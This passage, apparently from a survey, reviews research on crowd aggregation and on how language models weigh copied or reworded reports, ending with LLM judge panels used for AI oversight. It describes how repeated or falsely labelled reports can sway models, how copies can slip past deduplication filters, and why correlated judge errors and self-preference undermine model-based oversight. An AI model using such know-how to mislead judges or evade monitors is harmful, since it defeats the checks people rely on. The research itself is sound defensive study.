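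The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Becker argues from simulations that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement of this size, and the error in Zurich did fall slightly. Lorenz and colleagues attribute that fall to showing students the plain average, which was far too high and so pulled their low guesses upwards. Becker's own figures also support the Zurich warning about outsiders. In the networks with equal contacts, the spread shrank by 43% but the error of the mean shrank by only 10%. The mean was therefore about 0.7 standard deviations from the truth at the start and about 1.1 at the end, measured by the new, smaller standard deviation. Anyone who judged the crowd's reliability by how closely its members agreed would have been far too confident in an answer that had improved only slightly.

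Researchers still disagree about how much the network explains. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, names centralization as the key property. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the network's effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed. An earlier model fitted to the Zurich results, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), similarly emphasizes the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy. On the Zurich questions, for example, a student picked at random was usually closer to the truth than the plain average, so a group that followed one random leader would often have beaten a group that converged on its mean. That advantage should largely disappear with percentages, because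 nobody can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Partisans who hear only from their own side

Becker, Porter and Centola chose questions on which people often want a particular answer, such as how much unemployment changed under Barack Obama, unlike estimating candies in a jar. Each group consisted only of Republicans or only of Democrats, so everyone heard from people likely to share their bias (George Washington University, *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, 2019). Individual answers still became 35% more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together, although nobody had seen the other side's estimates. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of participants as 1,120, while Inverse counts 2,240 across two experiments. Chuang and colleagues reanalysed the human data and found that the error of the group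 averages had fallen by about 33% of the true value (with a standard error of about 7 points), compared with at most 8% for language models playing the same roles.

This is evidence that a crowd can reduce an error that most of its members share, without new information from outside. This works only if some members don't share the error and stick to their answers. If every Republican in a group had read the same false figure, and nobody had reason to doubt it, there would be no accurate minority for the others to move towards. The participants also had a reason to be accurate, and Becker cautions that a group whose members would rather stir up controversy might behave differently.

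*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015), by Madirolas and de Polavieja, proposes a related correction that combines estimates according to how strongly each person resists influence. This requires people's answers from both before and after they see what others think, which ordinary posts seldom provide. It also assumes that people who resist influence more know more. Where the most stubborn people are the most misinformed, the method would increase the crowd's error.

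### One source counted several times

In Becker's networks, people saw averages and could not work out where the numbers came from. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested people who had all the information they needed to work this out. Participants estimated a number from several computer-generated reports. The reports were independent in one condition, while in the other several of them contained the same first signal, and the instructions explained how.

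In the town's terms, suppose four residents read their clocks. Ann's gives 8:40, and the other three give 8:10, 8:12 and 8:08. Ann posts her reading. The others each post the average of their own reading and Ann's, so the posts read 8:40, 8:25, 8:26 and 8:24. A reader who knows this can recover the original readings and average them, which gives a time between 8:17 and 8:18. A reader who averages the posts gets almost 8:29. Ann's clock then has a weight of

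¼ × (1 + ½ + ½ + ½) = 0.625,

when it should have 0.25.

Enke and Zimmermann score each participant on a scale where 0 means fully allowing for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 among 47 people given overlapping reports and 0.05 among 47 given independent ones. At 0.68, Ann's clock gets half of the weight and the reader arrives at about 8:25. With higher stakes, the median was still 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, it was 0.00, although individuals still varied widely. The naive followers in Eyster and Rabin's model would score 1, so the model overstates the typical participant's mistake in these experiments, and greatly overstates it when the overlap is easy to see.

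Most participants could do the arithmetic needed to find the right answer but approached the problem wrongly. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2017) reports that drawing their attention to the overlap and the underlying independent signals had large effects. That is encouraging for products that show where their claims come from. But these participants had a complete and truthful account of how each report arose, which readers of online posts almost never have. Trading does not always correct the mistake either. In an experimental asset market run by Enke and Zimmermann, it affected the market as a whole as well as individual traders.

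In 2019 Yousif, Aboody and Keil found a similar effect with news articles. They gave people several articles that agreed about a forecast for Japan's economy. The agreeing articles cited different primary sources for some readers and the same one for others. Both groups were about equally confident in the conclusion. This "illusion of consensus" appeared even among people who had just said that agreement among independent sources is more believable.

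Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes offered a less gloomy explanation in 2022. Readers may not assume that different primary sources are independent, since two economists can work from the same government statistics. If so, it makes sense to give several sources little more credit than one. When the researchers made clear that the underlying data were independent, people did put more trust in the genuine consensus. The original result may therefore reflect doubt that the several sources were independent, as well as misplaced trust in the repeated one.

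These experiments show that people give too little weight to one other person's judgement compared with their own, and too much to a judgement that reaches them by several routes. A crowd can therefore resist good advice from one expert and still believe a rumour that ten accounts repeat.

### Asking people what others will say

A majority vote gives the wrong answer when only a minority of the crowd is right. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to find such a minority by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, most people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia. If a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the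 capital, "no" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the rule correctly selects it as the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Suppose the question is whether the power failed before 8:30, and most residents only noticed the outage later. If it did fail before 8:30, 40% will say yes. If it failed afterwards, 10% will say yes by mistake. The residents know these figures and start out thinking that the two cases are equally likely. Someone with evidence for yes then considers it 80% likely, since 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and predicts that the share of yes answers will be

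0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%.

Someone with evidence for no considers yes 40% likely, since 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4, and predicts 22%.

| When the power failed | Share who say yes | Average prediction | Majority answer | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 8:30 | 40% | 27% | No (wrong) | Yes (right) |
| After 8:30 | 10% | 23% | No (right) | No (right) |

The rule works here because nobody is certain which case they are in. Every prediction mixes the two possible results, 40% and 10%, so the average prediction lies between them. The true answer is therefore always more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

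The improvement depends on people knowing which answer is tempting. In the first town in the discussion of the jury theorems, the news site misreports 20% of questions, but residents cannot tell which ones it misreports or in which direction. On such a question, only 30% give the correct answer. If yes and no are equally likely to be true, yes-voters expect about 57% to say yes and no-voters expect about 44%. When yes is true and only 30% say so, the average prediction for yes is 47%. Yes is therefore less popular than predicted, and the rule selects no, as the majority does. In any town where yes and no are interchangeable in this way, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's answer.

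The rule can also do worse than a majority vote. Suppose 10% of residents believe a false rumour that the power company cut the supply on purpose. They know that they are a minority, and predict that 20% will agree with them. The other 90% have barely heard of the rumour and predict 2%. The average prediction is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%,

so at 10% the rumour is surprisingly popular and the rule declares it true. Believers in a false theory and experts with rare knowledge can give exactly the same pattern of answers.

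Forecasts are a harder test of the rule than state capitals, because nobody yet knows the answer. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) tried it on football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other methods when they applied it to people who had proved their expertise. This suggests that the rule has a much smaller advantage for forecasts than for facts that a well-informed minority already knows.

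### Pushing an average forecast away from 50%

When people give probabilities, their average can be too cautious even if each of them is well calibrated. Suppose three residents have separate clocks, each right 70% of the time, and all three clocks indicate that the power failed before 8:30. Each resident reports 70%, and so does their average. But if yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the three clocks together give odds of

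(0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1,

or about 93%. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average p away from 50%, usually with the formula

p′ = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ].

Setting a = 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and larger values move it further. The right value here is a = 3, because the residents hold three independent pieces of evidence.

In 2014, Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing, drawing on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament on world events. The first is the caution just described, where each person allows for not knowing what the others know. The second is that probabilities stop at 0 and 100%. Someone who should say 97% can err upwards by at most three points but downwards by many more, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. Taking the median avoids the second problem but not the first.

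The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If all three residents looked at the town hall clock, they hold one piece of evidence between them and the forecast should stay at 70%. Raising it to 93% would do real damage. A common measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens, counted as 1 or 0. If the event happens 70% of the time, the expected score is

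0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

for a forecast of 70%, and about 0.26 for one of 93%. A person who always said 50% would score 0.25, so extremizing has made the forecast worse than no knowledge at all. The same danger arises if forecasters have discussed the question first, because each of them has then already taken the others' evidence into account. If they are overconfident, a should be smaller, and may need to be below 1. Past forecasts on similar questions can help to set it, provided that the overlap has not changed since.

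The formula keeps a forecast on the same side of 50% for any positive a. If a shared error has put the average forecast on the wrong side, extremizing with a above 1 moves that forecast further from the truth.

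## Experiments on how language models weigh repeated and copied reports

Enke and Zimmermann told their participants exactly how each report arose, but a language model that summarises posts usually has only their text. Bara proves that this can be too little to work out the correct answer. Suppose two residents both post that the power failed before 8:30, yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and each post is right 70% of the time. A reader should be 70% sure of yes if the second resident copied the first, but about 84.5% sure, as in the cascade model, if each resident looked at a separate clock. The posts are identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the posts must give the same figure for both. The midpoint, about 77.2%, is 7.2 percentage points too high for the copied pair and 7.2 too low for the independent one, and any other figure is further off for one of them. Knowing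 how often residents copy each other would improve the rule's answers on average, but they would still be too high for some pairs and too low for others.

### How much a second reading of one source adds

Reports that share a source are not always copies. Suppose a resident posts a blurred photograph of the town hall clock, and other people post the time they read from it. The clock is typically ten minutes off, and each person typically misreads the photograph by another five. If the misreadings are independent, the average of m readings has variance

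10² + 5²/m = 100 + 25/m.

A single reading is typically off by 11.2 minutes, the average of four by 10.3, and the average of a million by 10, because averaging cancels the readers' mistakes but not the clock's own error. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the million readings are equivalent to 1.25 independent ones. If a hundred people had each read a photograph of a different clock, their average would be off by about 1.1 minutes.

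The ceiling is lower still if readers tend to make the same misreadings. If their misreadings have a correlation of g, the variance is 100 + 25g + 25(1 − g)/m, and only the last term shrinks as readers are added. Copies of one language model could easily share misreadings, so Bara measured how correlated their errors were. A small model read memos about invented companies and worked out each company's total revenue. Each memo gave one division's revenue outright, a second division's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. When the model read the same memo repeatedly, its errors had a correlation of about 0.72. The memos were also deliberately inaccurate, typically by 50 when revenues averaged 500. The average of 32 readings was typically off by 87, compared with 96 for a single reading. If the misreadings had been independent, averaging 32 readings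 would have reduced the typical error to about 52.

In a study that took more than 20,000 model calls, Bara found that 95% intervals based on 32 reports on one memo contained the truth only 26.3% of the time. This overconfidence came from a fixed formula that pooled the estimates as though every report had its own source. The language model did not cause the error, because it read one memo at a time and was not used to set the confidence for several agreeing reports. The error disappeared when each report was on a different memo. With 16 reports on one memo, 40.0% of the intervals contained the truth. With 16 reports on 16 memos, 92.7% did, the same share as for a formula that accounted for which reports shared a memo.

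Even an aggregator with perfect information about sources needs some information about how its readers' errors are correlated. The formula that accounted for sources still assumed independent misreadings, and its coverage fell as low as 85% as the number of reports on one memo grew. When Bara added the correlation of 0.72 between misreadings, estimated from a separate set of memos, coverage returned to between 94% and 95%.

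### Copies inside the prompt

When a model summarizes many posts, it has to weigh them itself, without an outside formula. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested how 13 models do this when the prompt makes clear who observed something and who only passed it on. The models had to settle invented disputes, such as where an object was. For Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, repeating a report changed 2.0% of choices, adding a second messenger with the same observation changed 5.7%, and giving the second messenger a separate observation changed 58.7%. A separate observation changed 75.0% of choices for GPT-5.4 and 42.3% for GPT-6 Sol. These models can treat a copy differently from new evidence if they are told which is which, but the effect depends heavily on the set-up. In another part of the test, where the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence also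 varied, whether reports shared a source changed only 0.7% of GPT-6 Sol's choices.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) began with prompts that gave no such information. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, each backed by reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. When the claims were shown without reports, no model accepted more than 1% of them.

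| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they share a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run on a personal computer, accepted far more claims after three copies than after one report. For the two Gemini models, that increase could be due to chance. All four models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had only the reports to go on. The table therefore shows how readily each model becomes confident, not how well it tells truth from falsehood.

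When phi4 could answer "unsure" as well as "true" or "false", it called 33% of the claims true after one report and 96% after three copies, so the effect did not come from forcing a choice between true and false. Llama 3.2's answers depended on the number of outlets. When a single outlet had published all three copies, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, while phi4 still accepted 62%.

The fall in acceptance between three copies and ten is harder to explain. Llama 3.2 also accepted fewer claims when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports, so prompt length may partly explain the fall. Adding unrelated reports made no difference for phi4. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies exceeded the length limit and were counted as rejections, but excluding those answers, it still accepted only 61% of claims.

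The note that all the copies came from one wire story had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims that carried the note, including the true ones. Three copies of a story are worth at least as much as one report, so a model that counted sources correctly would have accepted about 64% of the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have taken the note as a warning. Anyone able to attach a false "same source" label could make it reject a true story. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise any model's acceptance.

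Rewording had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted every claim after three differently worded reports. This is not clearly a mistake, because different wording is some evidence of separate reporting, but a language model can now reword a story in seconds. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied rewording with real web documents on 1,635 contested questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Four models first answered a question and then read documents that argued for the opposite answer. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, and distinct documents did so in 63% to 68%. But when the answer changed, it took an average of about 1.4 distinct documents, compared with about two paraphrases. Asking a model which document swayed it is little help, since Llama 3.1 70B named the most influential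 document only 26% of the time on 200 of the questions.

A formula in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* suggests why repetition might have a limited effect. It describes how a message that proposes an answer changes the log-odds that a model gives to that answer:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + s.

The weight w shows how much of its earlier view the model keeps, and s is the push from the message. A reader who follows Bayes' rule has w = 1. On arithmetic questions, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. If equally strong messages arrive one after another, and each has the effect that the formula gives, their total push approaches

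s(1 + w + w² + …) = s/(1 − w),

which is between 1.25 and 2.9 times the push of a single message. The experiments did find that successive messages had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A limit of this kind reduces the harm from copies, but it is a poor substitute for recognising them. Exact repeats and paraphrases should have no push at all after the first report, and the pushes from independent reports should add up in full. The formula by itself treats them all alike.

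### Telling a model to count each source once

A natural remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using puzzles with exact answers. Each puzzle has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two independent sources that give three reports each. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between the correctness of reports from the same source. At 0 the reports err independently despite sharing a source label, and at 1 they always agree. The prompt gave the models all these figures, the starting probability of yes, and which reports shared a source.

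If all three reports from a source agree, the second and third add less as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.3, the second is worth 0.53 of an independent report and the third 0.18. At 0.6, they are worth 0.24 and 0.03. If yes and no are equally likely at the start and all six reports favour yes, the odds of yes are (0.65/0.35)^(2v), where v is the number of independent reports that three agreeing reports from one source are worth.

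| Correlation within a source | Value v of its three reports | Correct confidence in yes | Confidence if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 97.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 82.9% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Counting each source once is correct for copies, but it discards evidence in every other case. Shao and colleagues compared the models' answers with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source.

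Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct probability in all but two of 2,976 puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. When given the instruction, both models followed it exactly and reproduced its error. With independent reports, this raised their expected Brier score by 0.044, about a third of the score that even a forecaster who always gave the correct probability would get on these puzzles.

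Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave agreeing reports from one source too much weight at every correlation, which is the problem the instruction is meant to solve. It treated three copies as worth 2.9 independent reports. The instruction improved its Brier score by 0.030 when the reports were copies but worsened it by the same amount when they were independent. GPT-6 Luna had the opposite problem, with answers that mostly stayed too close to the starting probability. It rarely carried out the instruction correctly, yet its score with independent reports still improved by 0.014 because its answers moved somewhat closer to the correct ones. Whether a model follows such an instruction is therefore a bad test of whether the instruction helps.

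A gentler note, saying that copies and rewordings add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should avoid counting either too much or too little, was safer. Its worst result in the 16 combinations of model and correlation was a loss of 0.0002. But it helped less than the strict rule in the cases where that rule helped most. For Haiku with copies, the gain was 0.003 instead of 0.030. Developers can choose between the two by comparing a model's Brier scores with and without each instruction on questions whose answers they know.

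### Recognising a shared source and acting on it

In these puzzles, a label shows which reports share a source, but real documents from one source often look like separate evidence. A clinical trial, for example, may produce a main paper and several later analyses. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave five models a medical claim, such as that the drug erenumab prevents migraines, and a paper that supported it. They then added either a later paper from the same trial or a paper from a different trial.

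When asked directly, GPT-5.5 identified the separate trial in all 30 attempts, ten for each of three treatments. But when asked to weigh the evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. Across nine sets of papers, it responded correctly in all 45 attempts in which the researchers repeated a passage exactly or added nothing. Later papers from the same trial may contain useful new results, such as longer follow-up, so using one is reasonable, but counting it as a second study is an error.

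For two further treatments, Krishna and colleagues told the models to combine the evidence by trial and showed them the trial identifiers. GPT-5.5, which had made the error in four of five attempts for each treatment, now made it in none and continued to count the separate trial. The much smaller Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B still made the error every time. The experiment covered only five treatments, with repeated attempts on the same text, so it shows that the gap exists but not how common it is.

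Other studies also found that models can identify relevant information that then has little effect on their answers. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B could almost always tell which of two sources had the better track record, but swapping the records changed only about 1% of its choices. This rose to 26% when the researchers restated the relevant facts just before the question, and to 64% when they also organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing them. The disputes in this part of the test have no correct answer, so changing more choices is not necessarily better. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that, in logic problems, models went on to use 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

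Stronger models are better at using stated facts about dependence. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved puzzles that Haiku 5.5 and Luna failed, and the grouping instruction worked on GPT-5.5 but not on the two small models. Strength helps less when the model has to notice the dependence while doing something else, as GPT-5.5's record on the trials shows. Following sources can also do more harm to a strong model. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, the same evidence improved weaker models and harmed stronger ones. A model that simply adopts the answers of a source that is right 80% of the time becomes more accurate if it would have been right 60% of the time alone, but less accurate if it would have been right 95% of the time. Naphade found that larger models changed their answers less in response to documents, which would limit both this harm and the benefit of good documents.

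### Removing copies before the model reads them

A filter can remove copies before they reach the model, so it does not depend on how the model responds to instructions. Such copies are common in news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many of the matching articles. The researchers classified 150 matched pairs and found that the most common reasons for a match were a shared news agency story (52 pairs) and a shared owner (40). Another 27 were false matches caused by text such as login notices, but deleting that kind of text before the search did not change the 18.9% figure.

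The researchers then simulated a stream of news in which one model judged each claim and another learned the claims the judge accepted. Each false claim came with an original report and ten copies. Showing the judge only one report from each group of matching articles cut the share of false claims accepted by 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 for Llama 3.2 and 24 for phi4. It lowered the share of true claims accepted by at most 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because one report was usually enough for it to accept a claim. Replacing the judge with a rule that accepted any claim with three reports did much worse, accepting every copied false claim and only a quarter of the true ones.

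The filter's occasional misses explain why the gains were not larger. It recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance of catching all ten is

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

If it misses copies independently, then in the other 57% of cases it misses at least one, which looks to the judge like a second source. Someone who wants to deceive the judge can improve the odds by sending more copies.

When three language models each reworded 200 articles, this filter recognised none of the 600 results. Metales and colleagues therefore tried comparing names, dates, numbers and quotations. A rewritten article usually keeps the original's details, whereas a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to find another witness or figure. The new check treated an article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its details were new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.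 When the researchers inserted claims into real articles, adding this check cut phi4's acceptance of reworded falsehoods from 67% to 14% and its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of the falsehoods fell from 62% to 9%, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 10 points, because repetition had been making it more likely to accept those too. When the rewriting model invented extra names and details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the falsehoods and Llama 3.2 accepted 25%.

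Journalists who rework an agency story or press release usually add details of their own, and the check recognised only 17% of their articles as sharing a source. Bara's theorem implies that no filter that sees only text can avoid all failures of this kind. Bara also built an extreme case, with four reports on either a single memo or four different ones, and a filter that grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were. Changing the style of the explanations changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.04. The filter could wrongly merge similarly written reports on different memos, or wrongly separate differently written reports on the same memo. At every setting, at least one of these errors occurred at a rate of 85% or more. Real reports would rarely be this misleading, but someone trying to fool a filter could write reports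 that were.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* tested four small open models on passages from real documents, varying the number of records while keeping the words the same. Splitting text from one source into four records increased the probability that a model gave to the answer the text supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record reduced it by 9 to 32 points. A filter that wrongly merges independent sources can therefore distort a model's answer about as much as one that misses copies. A single record with four passages from a document also moved the models 3 to 30 points further than a record with only one of them, which is a reason to combine the reports in a group, since keeping just one can discard real evidence.

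### From invented claims to real posts

Reports influence a model more when they concern invented people than when they concern a familiar subject. When Metales and colleagues used claims that contradicted well-known facts, three copies raised acceptance only from about 6% to between 16% and 31% for phi4 and the two Gemini models. The same three models also resisted true updates to known facts, accepting only 11% to 39% of them after three copies. The results for invented claims are a better guide to how a model will treat fresh news or a new product, which it knows nothing about.

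Testing models on invented claims could understate the danger in one respect. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a wrong answer is more persuasive if the model already tends to make that mistake. People who post about a real subject may share misconceptions found in the model's training text. Their posts would then reinforce the model's tendency toward the same mistakes, and removing copies would not help.

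Tests that disclose every source show how well a model uses provenance in the best case. Even a small loss of information reduces accuracy. When Shao and colleagues gave full information, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 puzzles. When the correlation was described in words instead of figures, Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Both models still gave agreeing reports less weight when the correlation was higher, so a rough description is much better than nothing, but ordinary posts rarely include one.

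Posts also contain fewer details for a filter to check than news articles do. "Power went out at 8:40" contains one number and no names, so the check for new details would treat a second eyewitness's post as a copy. The filter would also let through posts from people who all relied on the fast town hall clock, if they described the evening differently. Metales and colleagues tested a deliberate form of shared error, in which two outlets agreed on a falsehood and published it in separate articles. With the filter, phi4 accepted 61% of these claims, compared with 62% without it.

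## Panels of language models as judges, forecasters and overseers

A crowd's members can also be language models. A company that wants to assess millions of its chatbot's replies, far more than people could read, may have another model grade them. Developers use such models to score AI systems and to label training data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) call both uses "AI oversight" in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

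A single model judge has biases, such as favoring long answers, so developers often poll several models, or ask one model the same question many times, and accept the majority verdict. Asking one model repeatedly removes only the randomness in its answers, so it does not help with a question that the model usually gets wrong. Polling different models could correct such errors, but only if some of the models are right where others are wrong. Condorcet's theorem assumes this independence, and researchers can test for it with questions whose answers they know.

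### Nine judges with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three main datasets, the models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

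On the first dataset, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula for the effective number of votes then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Panels of five already had 1.96 on average. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns who erred independently on items of similar difficulty. He added a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two chatbot answers.

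| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (other sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (two hypotheses) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (two chatbot answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel still did better than a judge picked at random, which would have been right 67.5% of the time on the first dataset. Kohli points out that an earlier study by Verga and colleagues, which favoured panels, compared them with the average judge. A panel therefore helps a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, but one who does know would usually do as well or better with that judge alone. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on the first dataset by 1.3 percentage points.

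Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but much less reliable than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the first 1,000 items and were right on 290 of them (91%). When the judges disagreed, the majority was right 63% of the time. If their errors had been independent, only about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 would have been wrong.

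Ambiguous sentences may explain some of the "errors", but not the whole result. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes, and the answers in RewardBench do not depend on a vote among annotators. Rewording the instructions or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. When the judges reasoned step by step, the correlation of their errors rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

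Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same items, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours the annotators because their own majority defined the correct answers, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct. The estimate also comes from pooled labels, without records of who gave which label.

### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

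Choosing judges from different companies helped Kohli's panel very little. The errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for two models from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern among more than 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models were more likely to agree on wrong answers if they came from the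 same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people as well. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models failed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and flaws in the test explained some of this agreement.

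To compare models fairly, Goel and colleagues built a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them if their errors are independent, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and the basic version of the measure is

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

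The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probabilities that models give to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

The cause is still unclear. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions made models only slightly more alike, so difficulty explains little of the trend. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave several models random strings and asked for random-looking answers. The models' answers were correlated even though the task had no right or wrong answers, which suggests that models share tendencies as well as false beliefs.

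### Judges that favour models like themselves

Shared errors also distort the scores that a judge gives. Kim and colleagues used the answers of one strong model as the key for marking others. Suppose that this judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%, and that both are right on 55%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge accepts wrong answers on 9% of all questions. It also rejects the 5% that the weaker model got right and the judge did not. The weaker model's score is therefore

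55% + 9% = 64%,

four points too high. Now take a stronger model that is right on 90% of questions, including 77% on which the judge is right too. By the same reasoning, it scores about 81%, nine points too low. Kim and colleagues found both distortions on the leaderboards, and weaker models from the judge's own company often gained the most. A judge that relies on its own answers will thus mark a better model down for disagreeing with it.

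Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine judges, working without an answer key, assessed written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Barring a model from judging itself does not solve the problem, because a different model may make many of the same mistakes.

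Differences between models can help when one trains another. Goel and colleagues had small models label data for larger ones, in 12 pairings across 15 tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy. The small models, after training on the tasks, scored 4.1 points higher than that, but the larger models finished 7.4 points above their starting level. The larger models gained more when their errors differed from those of the small models, although this link was much weaker once the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy (the correlation between similarity and gain shrank from −0.85 to −0.35).

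### Polling when nobody can check the answer

Asking a model for many answers works well in programming, where a developer can run each program and keep one that passes the tests. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether asking for many answers also makes them more truthful when there is no such check. They put yes-or-no questions to five openly available models and collected 25 answers per question in each setting. Three sets of 100 questions covered reading comprehension, common sense and future events. Another 35 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test.

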